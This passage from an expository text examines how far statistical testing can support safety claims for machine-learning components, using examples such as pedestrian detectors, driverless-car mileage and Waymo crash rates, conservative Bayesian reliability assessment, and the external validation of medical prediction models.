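In one case, an assessor begins 90% confident that the monitor meets its development target, a failure probability of about one in ten billion per classification. After about $9 \times 10^{11}$ classifications without a failure, the assessor has 95% confidence in an upper limit on the failure rate. The monitor then fails once, and that confidence drops. If the log records the type of failure, regaining 95% confidence takes about $10^{13}$ further classifications without a failure. If the log omits the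 type, the calculation gives a number about a thousand times smaller, so the assessor would declare the monitor acceptable again far too soon.

The reason is that a monitor can be reliable overall because it almost never makes one type of error. If that error occurs, the assessor has strong reason to doubt the monitor's reliability. If the log doesn't record error types, the assessor can't tell that this has happened, because the failure might have been of the more common type. The example assumes a tiny minimum probability for each type of error. If the assessor can justify a minimum only for the two types combined, then in the worst case no amount of later success restores 95% confidence.

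Salako and Muhammad call their targets illustrative. One car making ten classifications a second would need nearly 3,000 years to reach $9 \times 10^{11}$ classifications. They find that if nothing has failed, the type of error makes no difference. If failures have occurred and their types are unknown, the safe procedure is to repeat the calculation for every possible division into false alarms and misses, and to accept the lowest resulting confidence.

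### Deriving a component's target from system hazards

Safety engineers can reply that a component metric is legitimate if they derive it from the hazards of the whole system. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, have little confidence in test-set performance as safety evidence, but they accept component measurements when engineers show how the measurements indicate that the system meets its safety goals. Hawkins and colleagues likewise require targets for the outputs that the hazard analysis identifies as safety-related, and "not just generic performance measures".

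Such a derivation starts with a hazard, an acceptable level of risk, and the specific way the component's output could contribute to the hazard. Engineers then decide how much of the risk reduction must come from the component. A second sensor that works without machine learning may justify a looser target. A human supervisor may also justify one, although Hawkins and colleagues warn that people tend to trust automation too much.

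The engineers next make the requirement measurable. For Burton's example, "detect a pedestrian in the road", they have to specify what counts as a pedestrian, the distance and degree of occlusion at which the detector must still find one, and how many misses in a row the system can tolerate.

SMIRK's safety case includes most of these steps. Its top requirement is that the car brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Borg and colleagues derived a requirement about missed pedestrians from the "if" and one about ghost braking from the "only if". The radar activates the detector at a four-second limit, which they also checked against braking distances at different speeds.

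The numerical targets have a weaker basis. The required accuracy of 93% within 80 metres came from an example in the AMLAS guidance, and an earlier paper inspired the limits on misses and false positives. Borg and colleagues confirmed the 93% in a feasibility analysis and in system tests, but they did not calculate it from a tolerable rate of injuries, which Paterson and colleagues' method for stop signs would require.

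Hawkins and colleagues also want engineers to validate the targets, either by having domain experts review them or by simulating a system that meets them. For the invented braking system, engineers could simulate two detectors that each miss 0.5% of pedestrians, one at random and the other whenever someone is pushing a bicycle. If both meet the target but the car hits people when it uses the second, the target needs a separate limit for each kind of pedestrian.

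## How much a finite test can show about rare failures

Even with a sound target for a component, engineers can test the component on only a finite number of examples, so chance affects how many failures they see. How much this matters depends on the size of the test and on how rare the failures need to be. To look at chance alone, we assume that the other premises hold and that the labels are correct.

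### What a run without failures shows

A test with no failures is the simplest to interpret. Let $p$ be the probability that a system fails on one demand, meaning one occasion on which it has to act. If the demands are independent of one another, the probability of $n$ demands without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. An engineer who wants to rule out a failure probability of $p$ can choose a small number $\alpha$ and keep testing until a system that bad would have had at most a probability of $\alpha$ of getting through:

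$$(1-p)^n \le \alpha, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

The confidence is then $1-\alpha$. For 95% confidence, $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so the engineer needs about $3/p$ demands without a failure. For 99% confidence the number is about $4.6/p$. Showing that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands therefore takes about 3,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence and about 4,600 at 99%. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the second figure as 4,602, on the assumptions that whoever marks the test recognises every failure and that each kind of demand is as likely in the test as in use.

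Here, 95% confidence means that a system that fails more often than the bound allows would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. This differs from a 95% probability that this particular system meets the bound, which also depends on how plausible that was before the test.

The pedestrian detector's tolerance of 1% is undemanding by comparison, since a detector that found 299 pedestrians in a row would meet it at 95% confidence. The invented detector did miss people, 200 out of 40,000, so the engineer needs an interval for its miss rate:

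$$0.005 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.005 \times 0.995}{40{,}000}},$$

or 0.43% to 0.57%. The whole interval lies well below 1%, so a team with this many labelled pedestrians seems to have little to fear from luck.

### Images from the same drive

The interval is too narrow if the 40,000 outcomes depend on one another. Pedestrians filmed on the same drive share the weather, the light, the street and the dirt on the lens, so a detector that misses one is more likely to miss others.

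Suppose that the images come from 400 drives, with 100 pedestrians from each. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two outcomes from the same drive. It is 0 if they are unrelated, and 1 if the detector always misses either everyone on a drive or nobody. If a single outcome has variance $\sigma^2$, the sum of $m$ outcomes from one drive has variance $m\sigma^2 + m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$. Dividing by $m^2$ gives the variance of their average:

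$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\,\big[1 + (m-1)\rho\big].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. With $m = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$ it is 50.5, so the 40,000 images are equivalent to $40{,}000/50.5$, or about 790, independent ones. The score of 99.5% then corresponds to about four misses in 790. An exact calculation for so few misses puts the true miss rate between roughly 0.1% and 1.3%. The upper end is above the tolerance, so the test no longer shows that the detector meets its target.

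A correlation of 0.5 is high, and a team can estimate the real value by checking how unevenly the misses fall across drives. At 0.1, the images would be worth about 3,700 independent ones, and the detector would pass again. More images from the same drives would hardly help. At a correlation of 0.5, the 400 drives can never be worth more than 800 independent images, however many are taken from each. Taking ten images from each of 4,000 drives would also give 40,000 images, but at that correlation they would be worth about 7,300 independent ones. Reports of test results should therefore give the number of drives, patients or hospitals as well as the number of images.

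### Deaths on the road

A miss rate of 1% is a modest requirement for one component, but the failures that matter most for a whole vehicle are far rarer. In 2016, American roads saw 1.18 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles, or one every 85 million miles. By the rule of $3/p$, a new kind of car would have to drive 255 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that it kills no more often than that. Koopman, Kane and Black (2019), in *The Insufficient Testing Pitfall for autonomous system safety*, also work out what happens when the record isn't clean. If $M$ is the acceptable average distance between deaths and $r$ people have died in separate crashes, the required distance is

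$$\frac{M}{2}\,\chi^2_{0.95,\;2r+2},$$

where the second factor is the value that a chi-square variable with $2r+2$ degrees of freedom stays below 95% of the time. After one death the total rises to 403 million miles, and after two to 535 million.

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016). *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) restates its method and main figures. Using the 2013 death rate for human drivers, *Driving to Safety* calculates that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to demonstrate that they are as safe as human drivers. Demonstrating that they are 20% safer would take about 5 billion miles, with about 43 deaths expected over that distance. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve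 and a half years to cover the smaller distance and well over two centuries to cover the larger.

Developers might instead count minor crashes, which happen often enough to measure. Koopman and colleagues object that this works only if automated cars have the same ratio of minor to fatal crashes as human drivers. A car that rarely has minor crashes may still occasionally fail to brake at all.

### One failure in a billion hours

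Aviation engineers met the same problem decades earlier, with much stricter requirements. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about ten billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take over a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years, and one failure is too little data for a confident estimate.

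Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, then examined two possible ways around this problem. One was to use reliability growth models, which track the failure rate as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate the trend. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to less than 0.001 after the sixth. At that pace, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the flight requirement, and would need about 340,000 years of testing to encounter the last one.

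Testing faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs slowly. If a program handled one input a day and a computer could test each input in a tenth of a second, the test would take 1.3 years. A flight-control program handles ten or more inputs a second, so engineers have no idle time to skip. SMIRK's detector, with its ten images a second, has the same difficulty. (Importance sampling, which deliberately tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, tries to get round this in simulation.)

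Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that testing, reliability growth models, redundancy and evidence of good engineering practice each have limits, and that even combined they can fall several orders of magnitude short of demonstrating the required dependability. In that case, society can do without the system, use it with limited confidence, or openly accept a less strict requirement.

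Some engineers argued that if nobody can demonstrate a rate of one failure in a billion hours, regulators are right to certify software by how carefully its makers developed it. Others thought that no one should attach probabilities to design faults. In their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini reply that careful development does not guarantee extreme reliability, and that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how well its recommended practices work. Choosing between two sets of practices also requires asking how often systems certified under each will fail, which is a question about probability.

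Certification by careful development is weaker still for learned components, to which many of the recommended practices do not apply.

Littlewood and Strigini also say that they set no fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, on the reliability that can be proved, though many readers thought they had. What engineers can show depends on the system, the budget and the confidence they want, and fast computers have since made very long simulated tests affordable. As those tests get longer, chance matters less than whether the simulator is faithful and whether the program that marks the results can be trusted.

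### Starting from what engineers already believe

The calculations so far ignore everything engineers knew before the test. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge, but it normally requires a complete prior distribution, which gives a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody has such detailed evidence, and when failures are rare, the parts of the prior that an assessor makes up can decide the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Salako and Muhammad applied to failure logs, avoids this by requiring only a few beliefs and assuming the worst about the rest.

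If an expert is 99% confident that a system fails less than once in 100,000 demands, the probability of failure on the next demand could still be about 0.01. The expert has said nothing about the remaining 1%, which in the worst case belongs to a system that fails every time. Bishop and colleagues, who introduced the approach, had met the argument in practice that such an expert could surely treat a failure rate of no more than one in 1,000 as certain. The worst-case probability is ten times that. Testing soon rules out this extreme case, because a system that always fails would fail its first test.

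Zhao and colleagues apply the method to deaths per mile, in these steps:

1. The assessor states a belief that the evidence can support. With probability $\theta$, the car's death rate is no higher than $\epsilon$, the goal that its engineers were aiming for. The rate also cannot be lower than some tiny floor, because tyres burst and engines fail.
2. The assessor chooses the claim to test, for example that the death rate is no higher than $p$, the rate for human drivers.
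3. Many prior distributions agree with the stated belief. The assessor looks for the one that leaves the least confidence in the claim after $n$ miles without a death.
4. Zhao and colleagues proved that this worst prior puts all its probability on two points. The share $\theta$ sits at $\epsilon$, the highest rate that still meets the goal. The remaining $1-\theta$ sits just above $p$, the lowest rate that makes the claim false. This brings the good and bad cars as close together as the stated belief allows, so a clean record does the least to tell them apart.
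5. Bayes' theorem then gives the confidence in the claim:

$$\frac{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta\,(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)\,(1-p)^n}.$$

In their worked case, $p$ is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and the engineers were aiming for a rate a hundred times lower. An assessor who is 90% confident that they succeeded starts with odds of 9 to 1, and confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. The record must therefore be 19/9, or about 2.1, times as probable for the good car as for the bad one. Since that ratio is close to $e^{n(p-\epsilon)}$,

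$$n \approx \frac{\ln(19/9)}{p-\epsilon} \approx 69 \text{ million miles},$$

a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND study. If the assessor is only 10% confident at the start, the same calculation gives 476 million.

Most of the saving comes from the initial 90%. The 69 million miles only reduce the assessor's doubt from 10% to 5%, so the result depends heavily on the reasons for that starting figure. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem could provide such reasons. It would stop the car without using machine learning, and engineers could verify it by conventional means. An assessor has much less reason for a high starting figure when the only evidence for a learned detector is a test score. No number of miles will support a claim that the rate is below $\epsilon$, because the assessor expressed no belief about lower rates.

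A single death changes the calculation drastically, because the worst prior then assigns the good car the lowest rate allowed. In this example that is one death in $10^{15}$ miles, a rate at which even one death is extremely unlikely. The assessor now needs 3.9 billion miles to claim a rate below 4.12 deaths per billion miles, compared with 1.15 billion under a standard Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all rates as equally likely.

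The old test record is also weaker evidence after a move to a new city or a major software update. Suppose the car has completed its 69 million miles and then moves to another city. If the assessor is certain that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs no further test miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, the car needs about 19 million more. At 80% confidence it needs about 170 million, which is more than the first city required. This is because the assessor had strong reasons to believe that the car met its goal in the first city, but has only a weaker belief that it is no worse in the second. The same figures apply when a new software version replaces the old one.

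The most conservative prior depends on the claim being assessed. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, find that the most conservative priors for whether software will get through its next demands differ from those for whether its failure rate is below a limit. According to Zhao and colleagues, an assessor who uses the most conservative prior for one question to answer another will err towards optimism.

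The method also usually assumes that demands are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, drop that assumption and let each outcome depend on the one before. Software failures do cluster, for instance when similar inputs repeatedly trigger the same fault, or when a first failure corrupts the program's memory. If a system nearly always repeats its last outcome and its first outcome is a success, it will pass a test of almost any length, although it could have failed just as persistently. Even a very long run of successes therefore doesn't distinguish this system from a reliable one. Salako and Zhao find that an assessor who starts with too little confidence can lose confidence as the successes mount. In some cases a record with a few failures supports more confidence than a perfect one, which makes sense if a failure followed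 by a success is evidence that outcomes don't simply repeat.

### Two systems that must both fail

Engineers can also reduce how reliable each part needs to be by adding a second system that acts when the first one fails. If each system fails once in 1,000 demands and the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. Confirming the joint rate directly at 95% confidence would take three million demands without a joint failure, whereas confirming each system's own rate would take only about 3,000 demands without a failure.

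The Sizewell B nuclear power station in England benefited from such a design. Bishop and colleagues recount that its computerised protection system was meant to fail at most once in 10,000 demands, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. The station also had a simpler hardware protection system. A review of the whole safety case found that, partly because of this second system, a failure rate of one in 1,000 demands would be acceptable for the software. Regulators licensed the reactor on that basis, and later statistical tests supported the figure with high confidence.

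The arithmetic for the pair depends on independent failures. In general,

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = \Pr(A \text{ fails}) \times \Pr(B \text{ fails} \mid A \text{ fails}).$$

If $B$ fails in one out of ten of the situations that defeat $A$, the pair fails once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the independent calculation predicts. Measuring how often $B$ fails when $A$ does brings back the original difficulty. To show that $B$ fails in fewer than one in 1,000 of $A$'s failures, engineers need about 3,000 failures of $A$, which take about three million demands to collect if $A$ fails once per 1,000 demands. Butler and Finelli conclude that neither experiments nor expert opinion can justify assuming independence at extremely high reliability. They add that experiments with separately written versions of the same program support this conclusion.

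There is more reason to expect different failures from two sensors that work on different physical principles than from two neural networks trained on the same pictures, though heavy rain can still affect both sensors. How a designer combines them also matters. SMIRK's pairing of radar and detector guards against ghost braking but not against missed pedestrians, because a miss by either one prevents braking.

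### What driverless fleets have now shown

Driverless taxis have covered enough distance to settle some of these questions after release. On 24 September, Waymo (2026), the largest American operator, announced its latest figures, which cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. Waymo compares its crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes on surface streets in the same areas, weighting those records by where its own cars drive. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to allow for unreported ones.

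| Crash outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Even the last row, which has the fewest crashes, implies about three crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If we treat the human rate as exact, a 95% interval for the reduction is about 85% to 99%.

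*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), an independent study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. The researchers read the crash reports that companies must file with the federal government and judged which crashes an ordinary driver would have reported to the police. For 2021 to 2024, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 68% below the human rate. Carrier Management (2026) reports that this figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. Given random variation in that count, Waymo's rate could be between about 1.0 and 1.6 crashes per million miles, compared with the human rate of 4.06 reported in TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The judgements about which crashes were reportable were subjective, but they would have to be wrong by a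 large factor to close that gap. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but slightly higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

Deaths are still too rare to compare with the rate for human drivers. Waymo's total mileage has passed the 255 million miles in the earlier calculation, but that figure applies only to a record with no deaths, and Waymo does not report deaths separately from serious injuries because it considers the mileage too small. At the 2016 national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over the same distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than that, they would still have a 4% chance of causing none. The national rate is also a poor comparison for driving on city streets without freeways, and Waymo advises against using national averages.

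Smaller parts of the record have the same weakness. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about two over that distance, and a car with their crash rate would have a 15% chance of having none. Waymo does not yet publish a freeway comparison because its mileage there is limited. Its cities also get hardly any snow.

The figures also combine every software version that has driven without a human driver. Waymo says this is normal in vehicle safety studies and that splitting the data would leave too few crashes in each part. The combined record can show whether the service has reduced crashes so far. A new release has no record of its own, and Waymo uses a safety case to decide whether it is safe enough before it goes on the road.

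## Whether the test data represent the conditions of use

Waymo's record comes from the streets where its cars carry passengers. Before release, a team has only a held-out test set made from the data it could collect. Even if the set is large enough to keep sampling error small, it may give a wrong estimate of the miss rate in use, because the test distribution $P$ can differ from the operating distribution $Q$.

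### Three meanings of "representative"

Nearly everyone agrees that test data should be representative, but the word has several meanings. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace it through more than a century of statistics, and count typicality, proportionate match, coverage and generalisability among its senses. A claim that test data are representative may mean any of these:

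- Random sample of use: each pedestrian whom the cars meet is equally likely to appear in the test.
- Coverage: the test contains enough pedestrians in every relevant condition.
- Match in what affects failures: the conditions that change the miss rate are as common in the test as on the road, whatever else differs.

To compare them exactly, suppose that engineers sort pedestrians into conditions, such as standing in plain view or against a low sun. Let $p_c$ be the share of condition $c$ in the test, $q_c$ its share on the road, and $r_c$ the detector's miss rate in that condition, which we take to be the same in both places. Then

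$$R_Q - R_P = \sum_c (q_c - p_c)\, r_c.$$

A random sample makes every $p_c$ equal to $q_c$, apart from chance variation, even for conditions that nobody thought to list. Coverage requires only enough test examples of each condition to estimate $r_c$. A match in what affects failures requires the whole sum to be close to zero, so the shares of two conditions with the same miss rate can be wrong as long as their total is right.

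An invented example shows how these come apart:

| Pedestrians | Share on the road | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| In plain view | 90% | 0.2% |
| Against a low sun | 9.9% | 3% |
| In a wheelchair | 0.1% | 40% |

The miss rate on the road is 0.52%. A random sample of 1,000 pedestrians gives this rate on average, but has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users. Testing 1,000 pedestrians of each kind ensures that all three kinds are included, but gives an overall miss rate of 14.4%, about 28 times the rate on the road.

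The team could also film hired actors on a test track, keeping the three shares right. The images would give the correct miss rate if only the sun and the wheelchair affect this detector, even though they are not a random sample and show no real street. But if the team switches to a detector that also overlooks people in dark coats, and the actors all wore bright jackets, the same images would give too low a miss rate. Whether a test set represents the road therefore depends on the detector.

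Engineers can easily correct the test with equal numbers by multiplying each group's miss rate by its share on the road and adding the results, which gives 0.52% again. Chasalow and Levy credit the statistician Jerzy Neyman with the underlying idea. In 1934 he applied the word "representative" to the method of sampling rather than to the sample. Even a disproportionate sample could then be acceptable, provided statisticians knew how likely each member of the population was to be chosen and could weight the results accordingly. By the same reasoning, developers may fill a test set with difficult cases, as Paterson and colleagues expect them to, if they know how common such cases are in use.

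Engineers often don't know whether their test data represent the conditions of use. Nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative of a population whose distribution is unknown, as Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) point out in *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, a white paper by engineers from Airbus, Renault, the French railways and other organisations. Images are especially hard to compare. Engineers can compare the ages of patients in two datasets, but the numbers in an image file describe the brightness of pixels, which a safety engineer would have no reason to match. Delseny and colleagues consider it more feasible to show representativeness for mammograms, which all show the same part of the body and come from a calibrated procedure. They call the attempt futile for video of open surroundings unless engineers severely restrict the operational design domain, as Borg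 and colleagues did for SMIRK. Even so, engineers can detect some unrepresentative image sets.

Engineers also cannot match the test data to the conditions of use in every respect, because the match would have to hold for combinations of variables as well as for each variable alone. Only 20 yes-or-no properties of a scene have more than a million combinations, 26 times the number of pedestrians in the 40,000-person test, so somebody has to decide which properties matter. Chasalow and Levy retell an old teaching example in which a researcher who wants to estimate the average length of people's right arms picks the people whose left arms are closest to average. This works well because the two lengths are closely related, but the same people would give a badly wrong estimate of how much arm lengths vary. Matching a few chosen variables is only as reliable as the reasons for thinking that they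 govern the quantity being estimated. For a neural network, engineers often learn those reasons from its failures.

### What a random split can test

Many developers don't check whether their test data represent the conditions of use. They shuffle one collection of data and set part of it aside as the test set, so the score estimates only how well the model would do on more data collected in the same way. Anything constant throughout the collection, such as the camera, the town or the instructions to the labelers, is also constant in the test set, so the score can't be used to determine whether the model depends on it. If every pedestrian in the collection is standing on a pavement, a detector that relies on pavements to identify pedestrians will do well on both the training and test sets.

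Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, trained a model to recognise COVID-19 on chest X-rays. They measured its AUC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen patient without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model reached 0.76 on held-out X-rays from the same collection as its training data but only 0.67 on a second collection, even though that collection came from the same institution and an overlapping period.

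### Rebuilding two benchmarks

Models can score lower on a new test set even when developers follow the original procedure closely. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten. They drew images from the original sources and gave labelers the original instructions. For ImageNet, they used only photographs uploaded around the same time as the originals. Accuracy fell by up to 15 percentage points, of which chance could explain only about one. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5% but stayed in first place, while the best ImageNet model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and dropped only to third.

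A follow-up experiment by Recht and colleagues showed how much the way images are selected can affect scores. For ImageNet, paid workers looked at grids of 48 candidate images and picked those that belonged to a given category. Recht and colleagues built three test sets from the same pool of candidates and removed wrongly labelled images. The sets differed in the share of workers who had picked each image. Models scored 11.8 points lower than on the original test when that share averaged 73%, 3.2 points lower when it averaged 85%, and 2.1 points higher when it averaged 93%.

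This 14-point range is about as wide as the range of scores across nearly all the neural networks in the study, which came from years of research. A team building a pedestrian detector makes a similar choice when it discards images on which its labelers disagree. If it discards more of them, the remaining pedestrians are probably easier to see, and the score rises without any change to the detector.

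These were models of 2018 and earlier. Studies of hospital software have since tested the same premise where a wrong answer affects patients.

### Models that did worse at other hospitals

Epic Systems, whose software holds the records of more than 325 million patients, offers hospitals a range of ready-made prediction models. It develops them on data from a small number of hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the results of outside studies, which tested the models on other hospitals' patients:

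| What the model predicts | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model's performance stayed almost the same, but the sepsis model's did not. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection, and early treatment saves lives. In a study at the University of Michigan, summarised by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI), the model missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, even though it raised alerts for 18% of patients. Only about one alert in eight was correct.

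Part of this gap comes from different definitions of sepsis. The Michigan team used official diagnostic criteria, while Epic had relied on billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers grants that Epic "isn't wrong in their analysis" and says that the two sides define the onset and timing of sepsis differently. A hospital that compares Epic's figure with Michigan's is therefore comparing two definitions as well as two groups of patients. In another study that Patel and colleagues include, the AUC ranged from 0.54, hardly better than guessing, to 0.72 across nine hospitals. Differing definitions are a less likely explanation for that range, because the study presumably used one definition for all nine.

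Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, and by August 2025 it was running in 731 hospitals. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it in four health systems, each of which had first adjusted the model to its own past patients. The AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92 across 227,091 hospital visits, similar to or better than Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. Local data seem to have helped, although the new version also uses a different algorithm and no longer has some of the old one's faults.

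Even so, the same alert threshold caught different shares of sepsis cases in different health systems. To catch 60% of cases, one health system had to raise an alert at a score of 14 and another at 37. A hospital that copied the higher threshold could miss far more cases than it expected, despite an excellent AUC. Following Epic's advice, the study also left out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour before a blood count was available. These patients made up between 10% and 30% of all sepsis cases.

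*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) shows more clearly where an inflated score can come from. It reports on a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out images from the same two places and 0.815 on images from Indiana.

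Pneumonia was present in 34% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking patients by hospital alone, with every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, gives an AUC of 0.861 on the combined test. A network can exploit this difference because the hospital can be identified from the image. Zech and colleagues trained a second network to do this, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time. When they tested the pneumonia network on each hospital separately, its AUC was only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. Compared with these results, the network performed no worse on the Indiana X-rays. Its AUC of 0.931 was correct for the mixture of two hospitals, but much of it came from telling the hospitals apart, which does not help anyone working at only one of them.

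To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well in Indiana as on held-out images from the two hospitals. When one hospital had roughly ten times the other's rate, the network's score on the held-out images improved, but its score in Indiana did not. The hospital cue doesn't explain the whole drop in performance, because a network trained only at Mount Sinai, where the cue was useless, still fell from 0.802 to 0.717 on NIH images.

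Researchers call the hospital's identity a shortcut, meaning a cue that goes with the right answer in the collected data but not reliably elsewhere. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another shortcut, in a network that diagnosed skin lesions and relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious ones. The ink was an excellent cue in those images because it reflected the doctor's judgement, but it is no use for images taken before a doctor has drawn anything. One possible remedy is to edit the training images. *RoentMod* (2026) reports that a model depended less on shortcuts after its training data was expanded with chest X-rays altered by the RoentMod tool. However, models trained on far more real patients still did better on X-rays from other collections.

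Medical models often, but not always, perform much worse on outside data. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* (2025) cites a review in which most deep-learning models did worse on such data, almost a quarter of them by more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), a model that analysed speech fell from 0.98 to 0.78, while one that read brain scans rose from 96.4% accuracy to 98.2% at a hospital in another country. A lung-cancer model in *Real-world deployment of a fine-tuned pathology foundation model* (2025) had an AUC of 0.870 on 1,484 outside slides, which matched its internal results, but 0.772 on the 95 slides from one site.

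Published results may also come disproportionately from stronger models. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (2026) found that only 18.8% of studies had tested their models on outside data, and suggests that teams with stronger models may be more inclined to do so. Nobody could have told from the internal scores which models would perform as well elsewhere, which is why both Patel and colleagues and Wong and colleagues want each hospital to test a model on its own patients.

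### Equal scores from models that behave differently

Every network trained on the inked photographs would probably learn to use the ink. D'Amour and colleagues focused on faults that differ between models trained in exactly the same way. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They show that these models can behave very differently on other kinds of data.

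Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model, each infected person infects others at a rate $\beta$ per day and stays infectious for $D$ days. While almost everyone is still susceptible, infections grow at the rate $\beta - 1/D$, so a forecaster can estimate this difference from early case counts, but not $\beta$ or $D$ separately. Suppose the growth rate is 0.25 per day. A disease with $\beta = 0.5$ and $D = 4$ then fits the early data as well as one with $\beta = 0.35$ and $D = 10$, but infections peak at about 15% of the population in the first case and about 36% in the second. The forecaster can't tell from the early counts which disease it is, and testing on held-out counts from the same weeks doesn't help.

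D'Amour and colleagues looked for the same problem in neural networks by training an image classifier, ResNet-50, on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which determines the network's starting weights, among other things. They tested all 50 networks on ordinary held-out images and on stress tests, which are images chosen or altered to probe a particular weakness.

The copies performed almost identically on ordinary images, with an average accuracy of 75.9% and a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Their average accuracy on heavily pixelated images was 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated ones. Ten copies of a network that detects eye disease in diabetics showed the same pattern on a smaller scale, and their results varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing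 from the training data.

The pixelated images are an extreme case, since a classifier that is right a fifth of the time is useless whichever seed produced it. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in unusual positions and settings, the copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.2 percentage points. But two copies gave different answers for 51% of the ObjectNet photographs, compared with about 25% of the ordinary photographs in the same categories. Copies with nearly the same number of errors can therefore make them on different images, which matters in a car if one copy misclassifies children and another misclassifies lamp posts.

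In a safety case, evidence about one trained model therefore does not automatically carry over to the next. If a team tests its pedestrian detector thoroughly at dusk, then retrains it on the same data and again measures 99.5% on the ordinary test set, it still has to repeat the dusk tests, because the new detector may not work as well at dusk as the old one did. If some retrained versions work well at dusk and others don't, the team can use these tests to pick a good one, probably without accepting a lower score on the ordinary test set.

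### Predicting accuracy elsewhere from the test score

Defenders of test scores can point to a regularity in the results of Recht and colleagues. On the new ImageNet test, a model's accuracy in per cent was close to

$$1.11 \times \text{old accuracy} - 20.2.$$

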